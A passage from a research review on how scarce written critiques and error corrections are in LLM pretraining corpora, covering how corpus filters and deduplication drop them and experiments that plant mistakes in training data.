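Self-correction is no longer hard to obtain for post-training. OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million examples, so a median of 170 markers per example suggests a total of around 200 million. If only one in a hundred accompanied a real correction, the dataset would still contain about two million corrections.

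### Why rare text is hard to count

Even a good classifier trained to recognize critiques would greatly overcount them in a corpus where they are rare. Suppose a million documents include 1,000 critiques, and the classifier flags 80% of the critiques and 1% of the other documents. It would flag 800 critiques and 9,990 other documents, for a total of 10,790. That is about eleven times the true number, and only 7.4% of the flagged documents would be critiques.

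If we know how often the classifier errs, we can correct for this. Let p be the true share of critiques, r the share of critiques that the classifier recognizes (its recall), f the share of other documents that it flags by mistake (its false-positive rate), and q the share of all documents that it flags. Then

q = r·p + f·(1 − p), and so p = (q − f)/(r − f)

In the example, q is 1.079%, so p = (1.079 − 1)/(80 − 1) = 0.1%, which is correct. But this estimate depends heavily on f. If researchers believed f was 0.9% when it was 1%, they would calculate about 2,260 critiques per million documents instead of 1,000. If they believed it was 1.05%, they would calculate about 370. They would have to label about 150,000 documents by hand to measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points.

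An error rate from one corpus may also be badly wrong for another, even for something much easier to define than a critique, such as a phone number. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) searched ten corpora for personal information by matching character patterns, then checked 100 random matches per corpus by hand. In RedPajama, a general corpus, 94% of the apparent phone numbers were real, but in The Stack, a collection of source code, only 9% were. Even within RedPajama, only 30% of the apparent IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network) were real.

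Checking flagged documents by hand, as Elazar and colleagues did, takes far less work than measuring f directly. In the example, a reader who checked 1,000 of the 10,790 flagged documents would find about 74 critiques, and could estimate from them that the classifier had found between 620 and 980 in all. The number it missed is harder to estimate. The other 200 critiques are spread among 989,210 unflagged documents, or about one in 5,000, so reading 1,000 of those would probably turn up none.

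This asymmetry helps the scarcity claim in one respect. For a given recall, the true share of critiques can't exceed q/r, because correcting for false positives can only lower the estimate. If a classifier with 80% recall flags 1.079% of documents, at most 1.35% contain critiques, even if nobody has measured its false-positive rate. The same reasoning applies to Gandhi and colleagues' finding. If Qwen2.5-32B detected most of the backtracking it read, then backtracking is infrequent in mathematical pages, however many false positives there were. The finding would be much weaker evidence if the model detected only a tenth.

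Researchers could get a usable estimate by reading a random sample of documents, without any classifier. If one document in a thousand contains a critique, a sample of 10,000 should include about ten, and the count would rarely fall below four or above seventeen. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 1% or 0.01%. Researchers could also use labels like those of Wettig and colleagues to read more pages from forums and fewer from product catalogs, then weight the results by each format's share of the corpus.

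Labeling whole corpora automatically no longer takes very much compute. Essential AI released *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 23.6 billion web documents with labels for subject, page type, depth of reasoning and other properties. Producing the labels took about 90,000 GPU-hours. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) published more than three billion sets of annotations covering 18 properties. Their largest model needs only about ten GPU-hours to label a million documents.

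The labels are the harder problem. One of the labels in *Essential-Web v1.0* is "Evaluate", which comes from a classification of educational goals and means making judgements according to criteria. This is close to criticism, but the label could apply as easily to a careful film review as to a marked exam. Both projects also measured the accuracy of their small models mainly against larger models. Idahl and colleagues compared theirs with Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents. If critiques appear in one document per thousand, a random test of that size would include about three, too few to show how well a model recognizes them.

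### Share and amount

A small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. If critiques make up 0.01% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they amount to 1.5 billion tokens, or ten million critiques of 150 tokens each. By comparison, Gandhi and colleagues changed a small model's behavior using a collection of reasoning-rich pages that contained 8.3 million tokens.

The share of documents that contain critiques can be much larger than the share of tokens in critiques. The pages in *Essential-Web v1.0* average about 1,000 tokens. If 0.1% of those pages each contained one 150-token critique, critiques would account for only about 0.015% of tokens. Duplicates can also inflate counts of critiques. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates, so ten million critiques in a corpus like that could include several million repeats.

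It is unclear whether the share or the amount of critique in a corpus matters more for learning. The pretraining loss is a sum over tokens, so 1.5 billion tokens of critique contribute the same total whether the rest of the corpus has one trillion tokens or fifteen, which suggests that the amount matters more. But the share may also matter, because a model has a fixed number of parameters and must use them for the other 99.99% of the text too. Training may leave a rare skill half-learned because a slight improvement on common text reduces the loss by more. If so, a model could train on millions of critiques and still learn little about judging.

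Even a large total may include little criticism in any one subject. By Essential AI's labels, mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. If critiques were as common in mathematics as elsewhere, 1.5 billion tokens of critique would include fewer than 7.5 million tokens about mathematics. That is at most 50,000 critiques, covering everything from school algebra to research, and few would concern the mistakes that a current model makes.

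Developers who suspect that the share of critiques is too low can raise it by showing critiques to the model more often, if they can find them. Essential AI used a two-step search to find good mathematical text, taking the 116 million documents that its labels marked as mathematics and ranking them with a specialized classifier. The same method could work for critiques. Suppose one in a thousand of those documents contains a critique, and the classifier from the earlier example searches them. It would flag about 93,000 pages with critiques and nearly 1.2 million without. If a second classifier with the same error rates checked the flagged pages and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 74,000 pages with critiques and 12,000 without. In practice, two classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same pages, so a larger share of the result would be pages without critiques.

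## Where do people write criticism down, and what keeps it out of the corpora?

It is easier to find critiques in places where people regularly judge each other's work. These are the main ones on the public web:

| Source | What people judge | Where the judged text, critique and verdict appear |
|---|---|---|
| Q&A sites such as Stack Exchange | Answers, and sometimes the asker's own attempt | On one page, with votes as a rough verdict |
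| Published peer reviews | Research papers | Review and score on one page, paper in a separate file |
| Code review | A proposed change to a program | Comments beside the changed lines, with approval or rejection |
| Bug-fixing commits (saved changes) | Existing code | Old and new code together, often without a reason |
| Wikipedia revisions and talk pages | Encyclopedia articles | Old and new versions in the history, discussion on a separate page |
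| Corrected learner writing | Sentences and essays | Errors marked in the text, sometimes with a grade |

Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer communities, comes closest to what a critic needs to learn from. Its largest site, Stack Overflow, has more than 20 million programming questions. Readers vote answers up or down and comment underneath them. Mathematics Stack Exchange also has a tag for people who want a solution checked, where a good reply critiques a complete argument. Its guidelines tell askers to name the step they doubt.

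When a comment points out a mistake in an answer, the author can correct the answer while the comment stays up. A model trained on the page then sees a sound answer followed by a comment that calls it wrong.

Most journals keep their reviews confidential. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, and received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025. But the papers are separate files, so a corpus of web pages may contain the criticism without the work it is about. Reviewers also often write more about novelty, clarity and missing experiments than about whether a particular step in the argument follows.

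Code reviewers comment on the exact lines that a colleague proposes to change. A commit is less informative. One that replaces `<` with `<=` and has the message "fix bug" shows a mistake and its repair without an explanation. English Wikipedia's history of more than a billion edits also shows changes without explanations, and many edits only add or rephrase material, which doesn't imply that the old text was wrong.

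Corrected learner writing pairs each error with its correction, but the collections are small. Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020) describe several in *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*. One contains 1,244 texts from an English exam, and another has 3,600 texts from Write & Improve, a website for learners. A third pairs sentences from journal articles, mostly in physics and mathematics, with corrected versions, and they analyzed about 52,000 of its sentences. These corrections are about language, so a model could train on all of them without learning why 3(x − 2) is not 3x − 2.

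### Errors that nobody marks

Most web pages have never been corrected by a teacher. To build a dataset called CWEB, Flachs and colleagues took 13,574 sentences from 1,078 websites in Common Crawl and had two experts correct the grammar. About a quarter of the sentences contained an error, compared with 68% in a set of exam texts. General websites needed 209 corrections per 10,000 tokens, and government, university and similar sites needed 147, compared with 1,085 for the exam texts. Raw web text probably contains more errors than this, because the researchers first discarded incomplete sentences. The experts agreed only moderately on which sentences were wrong (Cohen's kappa of 0.39 to 0.44).

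Automatic correctors trained on learner writing performed worse when errors were sparse. The better system's precision, the share of its corrections that matched the annotators', was 55% on the exam texts but only 20% on CWEB, largely because it changed sentences that were already correct. When Flachs and colleagues varied only the proportion of faulty sentences in a test set, precision changed sharply while the share of errors found stayed the same. Training the system further on 4,729 CWEB sentences doubled its precision to 40%, but the share of errors it found fell from 20% to 15%. Kong and colleagues added correct proofs to their verifier's training data to avoid similar false alarms.

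They also tested a corrector that used the probabilities of GPT-2, an ordinary pretrained model, to replace unlikely wordings with likelier ones. Its precision was 51% on the exam texts, 15% on general websites and 9% on the more professional ones. One of its proposed edits changed "Get started at ACC" to "Get started with ACC". This is a practical limit on indirect negative evidence, or learning from what is missing. Low probability is a useful sign of error in a beginner's essay, but most unlikely phrases in competent writing are correct but rare.

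### Criticism that stays private

Teachers probably mark more worked solutions than anyone else, and nearly all of that marking stays on paper or in school systems that outsiders can't see. Schools have good reasons not to publish pupils' marked work. Editors send their notes to authors, most referees write for an editor and an author, and drafts stay on the writer's computer.

Authors often fix their work in response to criticism and publish only the repaired version. If a referee finds a gap in the fourth lemma of a proof, the mathematician fixes the lemma and the journal prints a sound proof, while the mistake and the critique stay in a few people's email. Public criticism therefore tends to be criticism that didn't change the text, because the author ignored it, disputed it or could no longer make changes. Errata and retraction notices are exceptions, but they are often too brief to teach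 anyone how to find the error.

Corpus builders can also use people's votes to choose pages without keeping the discussion that accompanied the votes. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. WebText contains the linked pages but not the threads in which users argued about them.

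### From forum page to training text

Penedo and colleagues document each step of building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, so we can follow an imaginary forum page through it. A pupil posts an equation and some working on four separate lines:

3(x − 2) = 12
3x − 2 = 12
3x = 14
x = 14/3

The next line is "The answer in the book is 6. Where is my mistake?" Someone replies, "The mistake is in your second line. The 3 multiplies everything in the bracket, so the left side is 3x − 6."

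The first step is text extraction, in which a program takes the main text from a page's code and leaves out menus and advertisements. FineWeb uses an extractor called Trafilatura, which includes comments by default, though users can turn this off (*Core functions*, documentation of version 1.6.4). Penedo and colleagues don't mention which setting they used, so it is unclear whether replies like this one stay in. Trafilatura also has a precision setting, which extracts less text to avoid mistakes. A current data-preparation toolkit, documented in NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html extractors.trafilatura*, keeps Trafilatura's defaults except that it also removes duplicate passages.

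Other pipelines treat comments differently. The annotators for *SWEb* (2024), a corpus of Scandinavian web pages, marked user comments on blogs and articles as text to keep. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) instead prompts a language model to extract the main text and lists comments among the irrelevant elements. In tests for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), about 72% of comments placed in web pages survived Resiliparse, the extractor used for the DCLM and Dolma 3 corpora.

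Forum pages are particularly hard to extract. *WCXB* (2026) compares extractors by F1, which is high only if an extractor keeps most of the right text and little else. All the extractors scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on articles, but they ranged from 0.52 to 0.79 on 113 forum pages. Some discard any part of a page whose code labels it as a comment, which removes the thread itself. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three extractors and then applied identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one extractor. A thread can therefore appear in one corpus and be missing from another built from the same crawl.

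Even if the whole exchange gets through, FineWeb then removes any page where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters, repeated lines contain at least 10% of the characters, or no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation. Our exchange passes the punctuation test, but whether it passes the other two depends on how people lay out their posts. FineWeb also discards very short pages, so the table is for a long thread in which every exchange has the same proportions.

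| Form of the exchange | Lines under 30 characters | Characters in repeated lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on separate lines, reply quotes all of it | 8 of 10 (80%) | 17% | Removed |
| Working on separate lines, reply quotes only the wrong step | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5% | Removed |
| Working on separate lines, reply quotes nothing | 4 of 6 (66.7%) | 0% | Barely kept |
| Working in one sentence, reply quotes nothing | 0 of 3 | 0% | Kept |

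Penedo and colleagues give the limit for repeated lines as 10% in their main text but 1% in their list of tested filters. Under the 1% limit, quoting one wrong step is enough to fail that test too. Usernames, dates and "Reply" buttons that the extractor leaves behind would also add short, repeated lines. A textbook solution that puts each equation on its own line can fail the same tests, so the filters aren't specifically biased against criticism. But a critique usually needs the text it judges nearby, and quoting that text is the easiest way to show which step is wrong.

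FineWeb can also exclude mathematics and code because it adopted a rule from an older corpus, C4, that removes any page containing a curly bracket. Many mathematical sites store a fraction such as 14/3 as `\frac{14}{3}` and let the browser draw it. If the extractor keeps that code, one fraction is enough to remove the page. Many programming languages use curly brackets constantly, and Penedo and colleagues warn that code is probably not prevalent in FineWeb.

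C4 also deletes lines that don't end in punctuation. On our page, this rule would delete all four lines of the pupil's working and keep the reply, so a model would train on a reply that refers to a mistake in the second line, but not on the line itself. Penedo and colleagues left this rule out of FineWeb because it would have removed about 30% of the tokens.

The next danger is deduplication, which removes near-copies of documents. FineWeb compares the five-word sequences in each pair of documents, using 112 hash functions (which turn text into numbers) in 14 groups of 8. If s is the share of sequences that two documents have in common, the chance that FineWeb treats them as duplicates is

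1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates, so it can lose a critique when another site copies a question and its answer but not the comment that refutes the answer. If the comment accounts for a tenth of the original page's sequences, the similarity s is 0.9 and the chance of a match is over 99.9%. FineWeb then discards the page with the comment about half the time. If the comment is as long as the question and answer together, s is 0.5 and the chance of a match is only about 5%, so the risk is greatest for short critiques. FineWeb deduplicates each crawl separately, so a critique missing from one crawl may survive in another.

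*GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes another corpus, which IBM researchers built from FineWeb. They divide the text into large portions and, within each, cut any passage of more than 50 tokens that repeats an earlier one word for word. If a blogger quotes a flawed proof in full and then refutes it, and the original proof comes earlier in the same portion, this step removes the quotation and leaves the refutation without the proof it refutes.

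Finally, FineWeb-Edu keeps only the pages with the highest educational value, about 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained a small model to reproduce the scores, and kept pages that scored at least 3. Under the scoring instructions, a page that touches on educational matters in a disorganized way gets 2 points. The description of a 4-point page mentions exercises and solutions. A page earns no points for identifying or correcting a mistake, so an untidy thread with an excellent correction could easily score 2 and be dropped.

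But the filter doesn't affect all forums equally. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On a Reddit sample, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 29.9, compared with 23.8 for one trained on FineWeb. On Stack Exchange, the FineWeb-Edu model did slightly better, with a perplexity of 8.9 compared with 9.1. This fits the earlier finding that the educational filter reduces the share of comment sections but increases the share of Q&A forums.

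Other quality filters also learn what good text looks like from finished writing. Emami Gohari and colleagues trained one on 200,000 good documents, of which 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts, stories and similar texts written by a model. Its 200,000 bad examples were web pages that a model had scored 2 or lower for educational quality. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a newer approach in which models edit pages as well as select them. On its data, the method rewrote 30% of pages and deleted 25%. Rewriting could keep a messy thread from being deleted, but it could also turn the pupil's mistake and its correction into a clean solution with the answer x = 6.

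### Mining forums for critiques

Some researchers have collected critiques directly from forums instead of relying on those that survive corpus filters. For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on threads from Stack Exchange and 16 of the more serious Reddit communities, such as r/AskPhysics. They treated each post as a question, the top-level replies as answers, and the replies to those as possible critiques. Good questions and answers were easy to find, but many threads contained no suitable critique.

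To find critiques, Wang and colleagues searched replies for keywords, such as "wrong", "incorrect" and "disagree" for those that found a mistake. They also checked whether the author had edited the answer after the reply appeared, which suggests that the criticism was useful. A reply that found a mistake had to score above 2 and higher than the answer it criticized. If a reply endorsed an answer or suggested improvements, both the reply and the answer needed enough votes. Wang and colleagues kept at most one critique per post and removed texts with links or images.

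These rules miss some of the best material. In our imaginary thread, the mistake is in the pupil's question, so the method would treat the correction as an ordinary answer. The correction also contains none of the keywords. Most requests to check a proof have the same problem. The voting rule also favors obvious mistakes, because a reply that finds a subtle flaw in a popular answer would need even more votes than that answer. Strong models now tend to miss subtle flaws.

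Votes don't guarantee a good critique either. In one training example, a Stack Overflow answer says that Internet Explorer 8 won't support a certain design feature and that Microsoft has announced no later plans. The critique begins "You are obviously wrong" and says that Internet Explorer 9 should support it. This critique seems to rely on later news, which doesn't show the model how to find a flaw in an argument.

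Wang and colleagues trained their critic model, Shepherd, on about 8,000 examples. Paid annotators wrote 1,317 of these, so fewer than 7,000 came from forums. The annotators saw a correct answer beside the flawed one and explained the errors, and about a third of their critiques concerned grade-school word problems. The forum critiques were more varied and informative but more informal. When the researchers added 100, 600 and then all of the annotators' critiques to the forum data, GPT-4 rated the resulting critics higher each time. That test used only 52 Reddit questions, and it doesn't show whether adding the same number of forum critiques would have helped as much.

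Human judges preferred Shepherd's feedback to that of Alpaca, which was built on the same base model and trained on 52,000 instruction examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Alpaca tended to praise every answer, including wrong ones. This supports the post-training version of the scarcity claim, since a few thousand critiques changed how the same pretrained model judged answers, although Alpaca's developers hadn't trained it to give feedback. Against ChatGPT, Shepherd won 49.6% of the judges' comparisons. It gave more of the most helpful feedback than ChatGPT, but also more wrong verdicts. For example, it rejected an answer about what frogs eat and claimed that some species live mainly on plants, which is false of adult frogs.

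Later builders of critique data have often turned from forums to models, as with UltraFeedback, or to experts, as with Kong and colleagues' verifier.

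## Does putting mistakes and corrections into pretraining help?

Because usable critiques are hard to collect from the web, some researchers have produced mistakes and corrections themselves and added them to pretraining. The most tightly controlled experiment of this kind is in *Physics of Language Models*, by Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu. The paper starts with an example in which GPT-4o was asked for the total weight of a set of nested boxes. It overlooked one box and answered 80 pounds, but reached the correct total of 120 when told it was wrong. Ye and colleagues conjectured that it didn't correct the mistake immediately because pretraining text contains almost no examples of immediate correction, since writers who notice an error delete it before publishing.

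### A corpus with planted mistakes

They tested this idea on iGSM, a dataset of word problems generated by a program, so that they could plant mistakes and be certain of the corrections. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High equals the sum of these two numbers. Several more statements like these follow, and the task is to find how many backpacks Central High has. The solution computes one quantity per sentence and keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. This keeps the arithmetic easy, and the hard part is finding an order in which each quantity depends only on earlier ones.

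The most common mistake on such problems is to start computing a quantity before working out everything it depends on. Ye and colleagues deliberately inserted this mistake into solutions. At the start of each sentence in a solution, with probability p, their program names a quantity that can't be computed yet and then writes a special token that means "go back". It may add further false starts, each with probability p, before it writes the correct step, so the average number of false starts per correct step is p/(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 0.2 and 1 when p is 0.5. The token marks the mistake, but the text doesn't explain why the quantity can't be computed yet.

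They trained small 12-layer models from scratch on only these problems, with values of p from 0.01 to 0.5. One set trained on about 39 billion tokens of problems with up to 15 operations, and another on about 52 billion tokens of problems with up to 21. Token counts were the same for every value of p, so models trained on more mistakes got fewer problems. The tests included problems longer than any in training, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions on the longest problems, which came in two versions, with the question at the start or at the end.

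| Probability of a false start (p) | 23 operations, question last | 23 operations, question first | 32 operations, question last | 32 operations, question first | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 93.3 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.9 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 96.2 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 96.4 |
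| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 97.5 |

The share of wrong solutions fell from 8.2% to 2.5% on average. Nearly all of the gain came on problems that were longer than the training problems or otherwise different from them, because the model trained without mistakes already solved more than 99% of the familiar kind. Each figure is the best of four results (two training runs, each with two ways of generating answers), so a difference of about a point could be noise, but the gains of 8 to 16 points on the longest problems are too large for that.

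### Do models learn to make the mistakes?

Training on mistakes mostly didn't teach the models to make them. With p at 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. With p at 0.5, they went back two to four times. They still found the shortest solutions, with almost no unnecessary calculations.

This makes sense if we look at the probabilities. Suppose p is 0.5 and, at some point in a solution, two quantities are ready and eight are not. The two correct choices share half of the probability, at 25% each, and the eight wrong ones share the other half, at about 6% each. A model that has learned these proportions and picks the most likely continuation will choose a correct step.

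Real mistakes are less evenly spread. Many pupils who expand 3(x − 2) write 3x − 2, and if most examples of this expansion in a corpus contained that mistake, the most likely continuation would contain it too. The iGSM result may therefore not apply to common misconceptions.

Ye and colleagues also tried masking the mistakes by leaving the wrongly named quantities out of the training loss. The model still receives them as input but is not trained to produce them. Masking made almost no difference to average accuracy, which was 96.3% with masking and 96.2% without it when p was 0.2, and 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without it when p was 0.5. Masking did reduce the number of false starts at the highest rate.

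### Detecting a mistake and repairing it

Models that had seen only correct solutions still contained a good deal of information about mistakes. Ye and colleagues froze such a model and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether the quantity a solution has just named can be computed yet. The probe was right 99% of the time, even on problems with 32 operations. One version needed only 0.25% as much training text as the model. The probe needs labels, but the model seems to learn to represent which steps are out of order from a corpus in which no solution starts on a quantity too early.

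The probe did much worse on the model's own mistakes, flagging the first wrong step in a solution only about 60% of the time. These mistakes matter most in practice, since a model tends to go wrong where it misunderstands the problem.

Ye and colleagues then deleted each sentence the probe flagged and had the model write another, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations and the question last, this raised accuracy from 78% to only about 80%, compared with about 95% for the best model pretrained on planted mistakes. Replacing the probe with a perfect detector helped far more. A missed mistake makes the solution wrong, and each false alarm uses up one of the ten attempts, so even a 1% error rate hurts accuracy when the probe has to check every sentence.

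*Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* concludes that a model trained on correct text can easily detect errors, whereas correcting them is a separate skill that needs its own training data. This supports the scarcity claim for text that corrects errors but weakens it for text that judges them. If models failed to recognize wrong steps because they had seen few marked errors, probing the model's internal states should have turned up much less evidence that it detects them. However, iGSM has only one kind of mistake, defined by a strict rule that every solution in the corpus obeys, and few subjects on the web are so consistent.

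### Cheap mistakes

Inserting real mistakes automatically requires an understanding of the problem, which is hard to build into a program outside a synthetic dataset. Ye and colleagues therefore tested two simpler methods on correct solutions. One inserts a quantity from a later sentence of the same solution as a false start. The other inserts any quantity that the problem mentions but the solution hasn't used yet. The table gives average accuracy over all tests. The model trained without mistakes scored 91.8%.

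| Probability of a false start (p) | Real mistakes | Quantity from a later step | Any unused quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 | 88.9 |

At low rates, inserting later steps worked about as well as planting real mistakes, and it requires no understanding of the solution. But at a rate of 0.5, which gives one false start per step on average, the model did far worse than it would have with no verdicts at all. This is probably because some of the inserted steps aren't mistakes. If a solution states two given numbers one after the other, the second could just as well have come first, so a "go back" after it is a false verdict. Masking didn't help (the average was 73.1%), which suggests that the damage came from the false verdicts and not from practice in making false starts. These results give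 a rough idea of what wrong labels do, which the theorems leave open. A modest number of false verdicts did no harm, but adding forum criticism to a corpus could make a model worse if too many of its verdicts are mistaken.

### Can the mistakes wait until fine-tuning?

Developers would prefer to add text with mistakes and corrections after pretraining, since repeating pretraining is expensive. Ye and colleagues took models pretrained without mistakes and fine-tuned them on planted mistakes with p at 0.2. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only small matrices added to it, and tried seven sizes of these matrices. The smallest lowered average accuracy from 91.8% to 85.2%. The best result was 92.9%, well short of the 96.2% from pretraining on the mistakes. On the easier problems, LoRA used as many tokens as pretraining had, so the problem wasn't a shortage of examples.

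Training every weight of the model for as many tokens as in pretraining did work, and average accuracy reached 96.9%. Models pretrained on planted mistakes for the same total number of tokens did no better. Whether the mistakes came during or after pretraining therefore made little difference, as long as the later training was long enough and could change the whole model.

Allen-Zhu went further in Part 4.2 of the *Physics of Language Models* series, concluding that training the full model also fails unless it lasts about as long as pretraining. The earlier paper describes such training only at full length, so it doesn't show how the benefit shrinks with a tenth or a hundredth of the tokens. Part 4.2 tests a different skill. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of web text, then gave them a simple puzzle that states the birth years of three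 people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of these others was born. Guessing among the three years succeeds a third of the time, and the best models were right only about half the time. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of such reasoning early in pretraining, but didn't test this on web text.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they planted errors followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The models learned to recognize planted errors but not their own. One of them flagged 94% of planted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of the errors made by a model without this training. For multiplication, the planted errors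 included more than 95% of the models' own errors, so a lack of similar examples doesn't explain the failure. Wu and colleagues suspect that a model's own errors depend on their context in a way that random ones don't.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a similar gap in a pilot study. Models trained on verified corrections became better at predicting corrections in new examples but didn't reliably recover from errors when writing the solution themselves.

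### Checking and backtracking in rewritten web pages

The planted mistakes in iGSM filled tens of billions of tokens. Gandhi and colleagues used only 8.3 million tokens, rewritten from real web pages, and studied how training on them affected what the model learned afterwards. They tested the model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

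They trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was mainly for a correct answer. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. As Qwen improved, it checked its work and backtracked more often, which Llama seldom did.

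To test whether the difference came from the training text, Gandhi and colleagues built two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, where they had found such behavior to be infrequent. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, picked out documents that showed checking, backtracking, splitting a problem into subgoals or working backwards from the goal, and others that showed almost none of these. It then rewrote both groups as a question, a series of thoughts and an answer. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. The researchers continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched the smaller Qwen model after training on the set rich in these behaviors, but improved little after training on the other.

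Because the sets had the same size and format, extra mathematics alone can't explain the difference. But the larger model was instructed to include the four behaviors when it rewrote the rich set, so some of the checking and backtracking probably came from that model rather than the original pages. Two of the behaviors, setting subgoals and working backwards, don't involve a mistake.

Llama is also unlikely to have learned a new skill from 8.3 million tokens, since Ye and colleagues used several thousand times as many. It had probably seen checking and backtracking in its original pretraining, and the extra text made it use them more often. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already appears in some successful attempts, as Gandhi and colleagues point out, so a small increase at the start could have had a large effect by the end. If so, the experiment fits the idle-ability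 explanation at least as well as the scarcity explanation.

Gandhi and colleagues separately tested whether the added solutions had to be correct. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Solutions that showed the behaviors but ended in a wrong answer helped as much as a set chosen without regard to correctness. Filler text of the same length left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so the improvement didn't come from longer answers.

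But a failed Countdown solution can still contain sound criticism. A player might try (30 − 25) × 4, see that 20 isn't 32, correctly reject several other combinations and give up. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models can learn from faulty criticism, and a fine-tuning study suggests that errors in the reasoning do harm. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mixtures of correct solutions and ones full of invented formulas and false lemmas. Accuracy on competition mathematics held up when a quarter of the solutions were flawed, but fell steadily beyond that, by up to 9 percentage points when all of them were.

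### Larger pretraining runs

Researchers have since added reasoning text to much larger training runs, but none of these projects isolates the effect of mistakes and corrections. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens. For some of the models, they replaced 20% of the ordinary text with worked questions and answers. Straight after pretraining, the model trained only on ordinary text averaged 52.7% on tests of mathematics, science, code and general reasoning, while the best model trained with worked questions and answers averaged 64.1%. In mathematics alone, the scores were 47.2% and 75.6%.

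Akter and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could make up for a lack of reasoning text in pretraining. After fine-tuning on 4.8 million reasoning examples, the ordinary model averaged 26.6% on a harder set of tests, and doubling the fine-tuning raised this to 34.0%. The models that had seen reasoning text in pretraining scored between 37.3% and 51.0% without the doubling. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary model still trailed the strongest one, 37.9% to 56.7%. This agrees with the iGSM result that late training doesn't easily replace early training, but only for the amounts of training they tried.

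One result counts against error-correction text as the cause of the gain. The model pretrained with 1.2 million long reasoning traces, apparently the same OpenThoughts set that had the most correction markers in Tsui's count, averaged only 55.0% after pretraining. The big gain came from a collection of 336 billion tokens that ranged from simple questions and answers to longer dialogues. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the traces had to fill 200 billion tokens of training, or about 167,000 tokens per trace, so the model must have seen each one many times. Adding the traces to the larger collection made no difference immediately after pretraining, but it raised the average by 4.3 points after fine-tuning.

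Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, prompted a model to simulate an expert's thoughts about existing documents and appended the result to each one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of this text solved 50.1% of grade-school word problems, compared with 19.2% for a model trained on the same number of tokens of plain documents. On competition mathematics the scores were 21.8% and 9.1%. The plain model was trained on about three times as many documents, so the commentary improved scores on these tests more than the extra documents did.

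These commentaries are closer in form to critique than most of the other additions, because one writer responds to another's finished text. But the model that wrote them was prompted to show a deep understanding of the document, not to find its faults. That model could already reason well, so the gain may reflect its knowledge of mathematics rather than the practice of commenting.

Adding more of this text doesn't always help. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a strong model insert thoughts into web pages, then continued pretraining Llama-3-8B on 10.5 billion tokens of this text. After later reinforcement learning, Llama averaged 34.8% on five reasoning tests, compared with 16.5% when the extra text had no thoughts. The same treatment lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model, on grade-school problems from 90.7% to 63.9%. Further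 reinforcement learning that rewarded thoughts for helping to predict the rest of a page brought it back to 89.1%. If scarcity explains Llama's gain, Qwen's original training may already have contained enough reasoning text.

### Solving problems and judging answers

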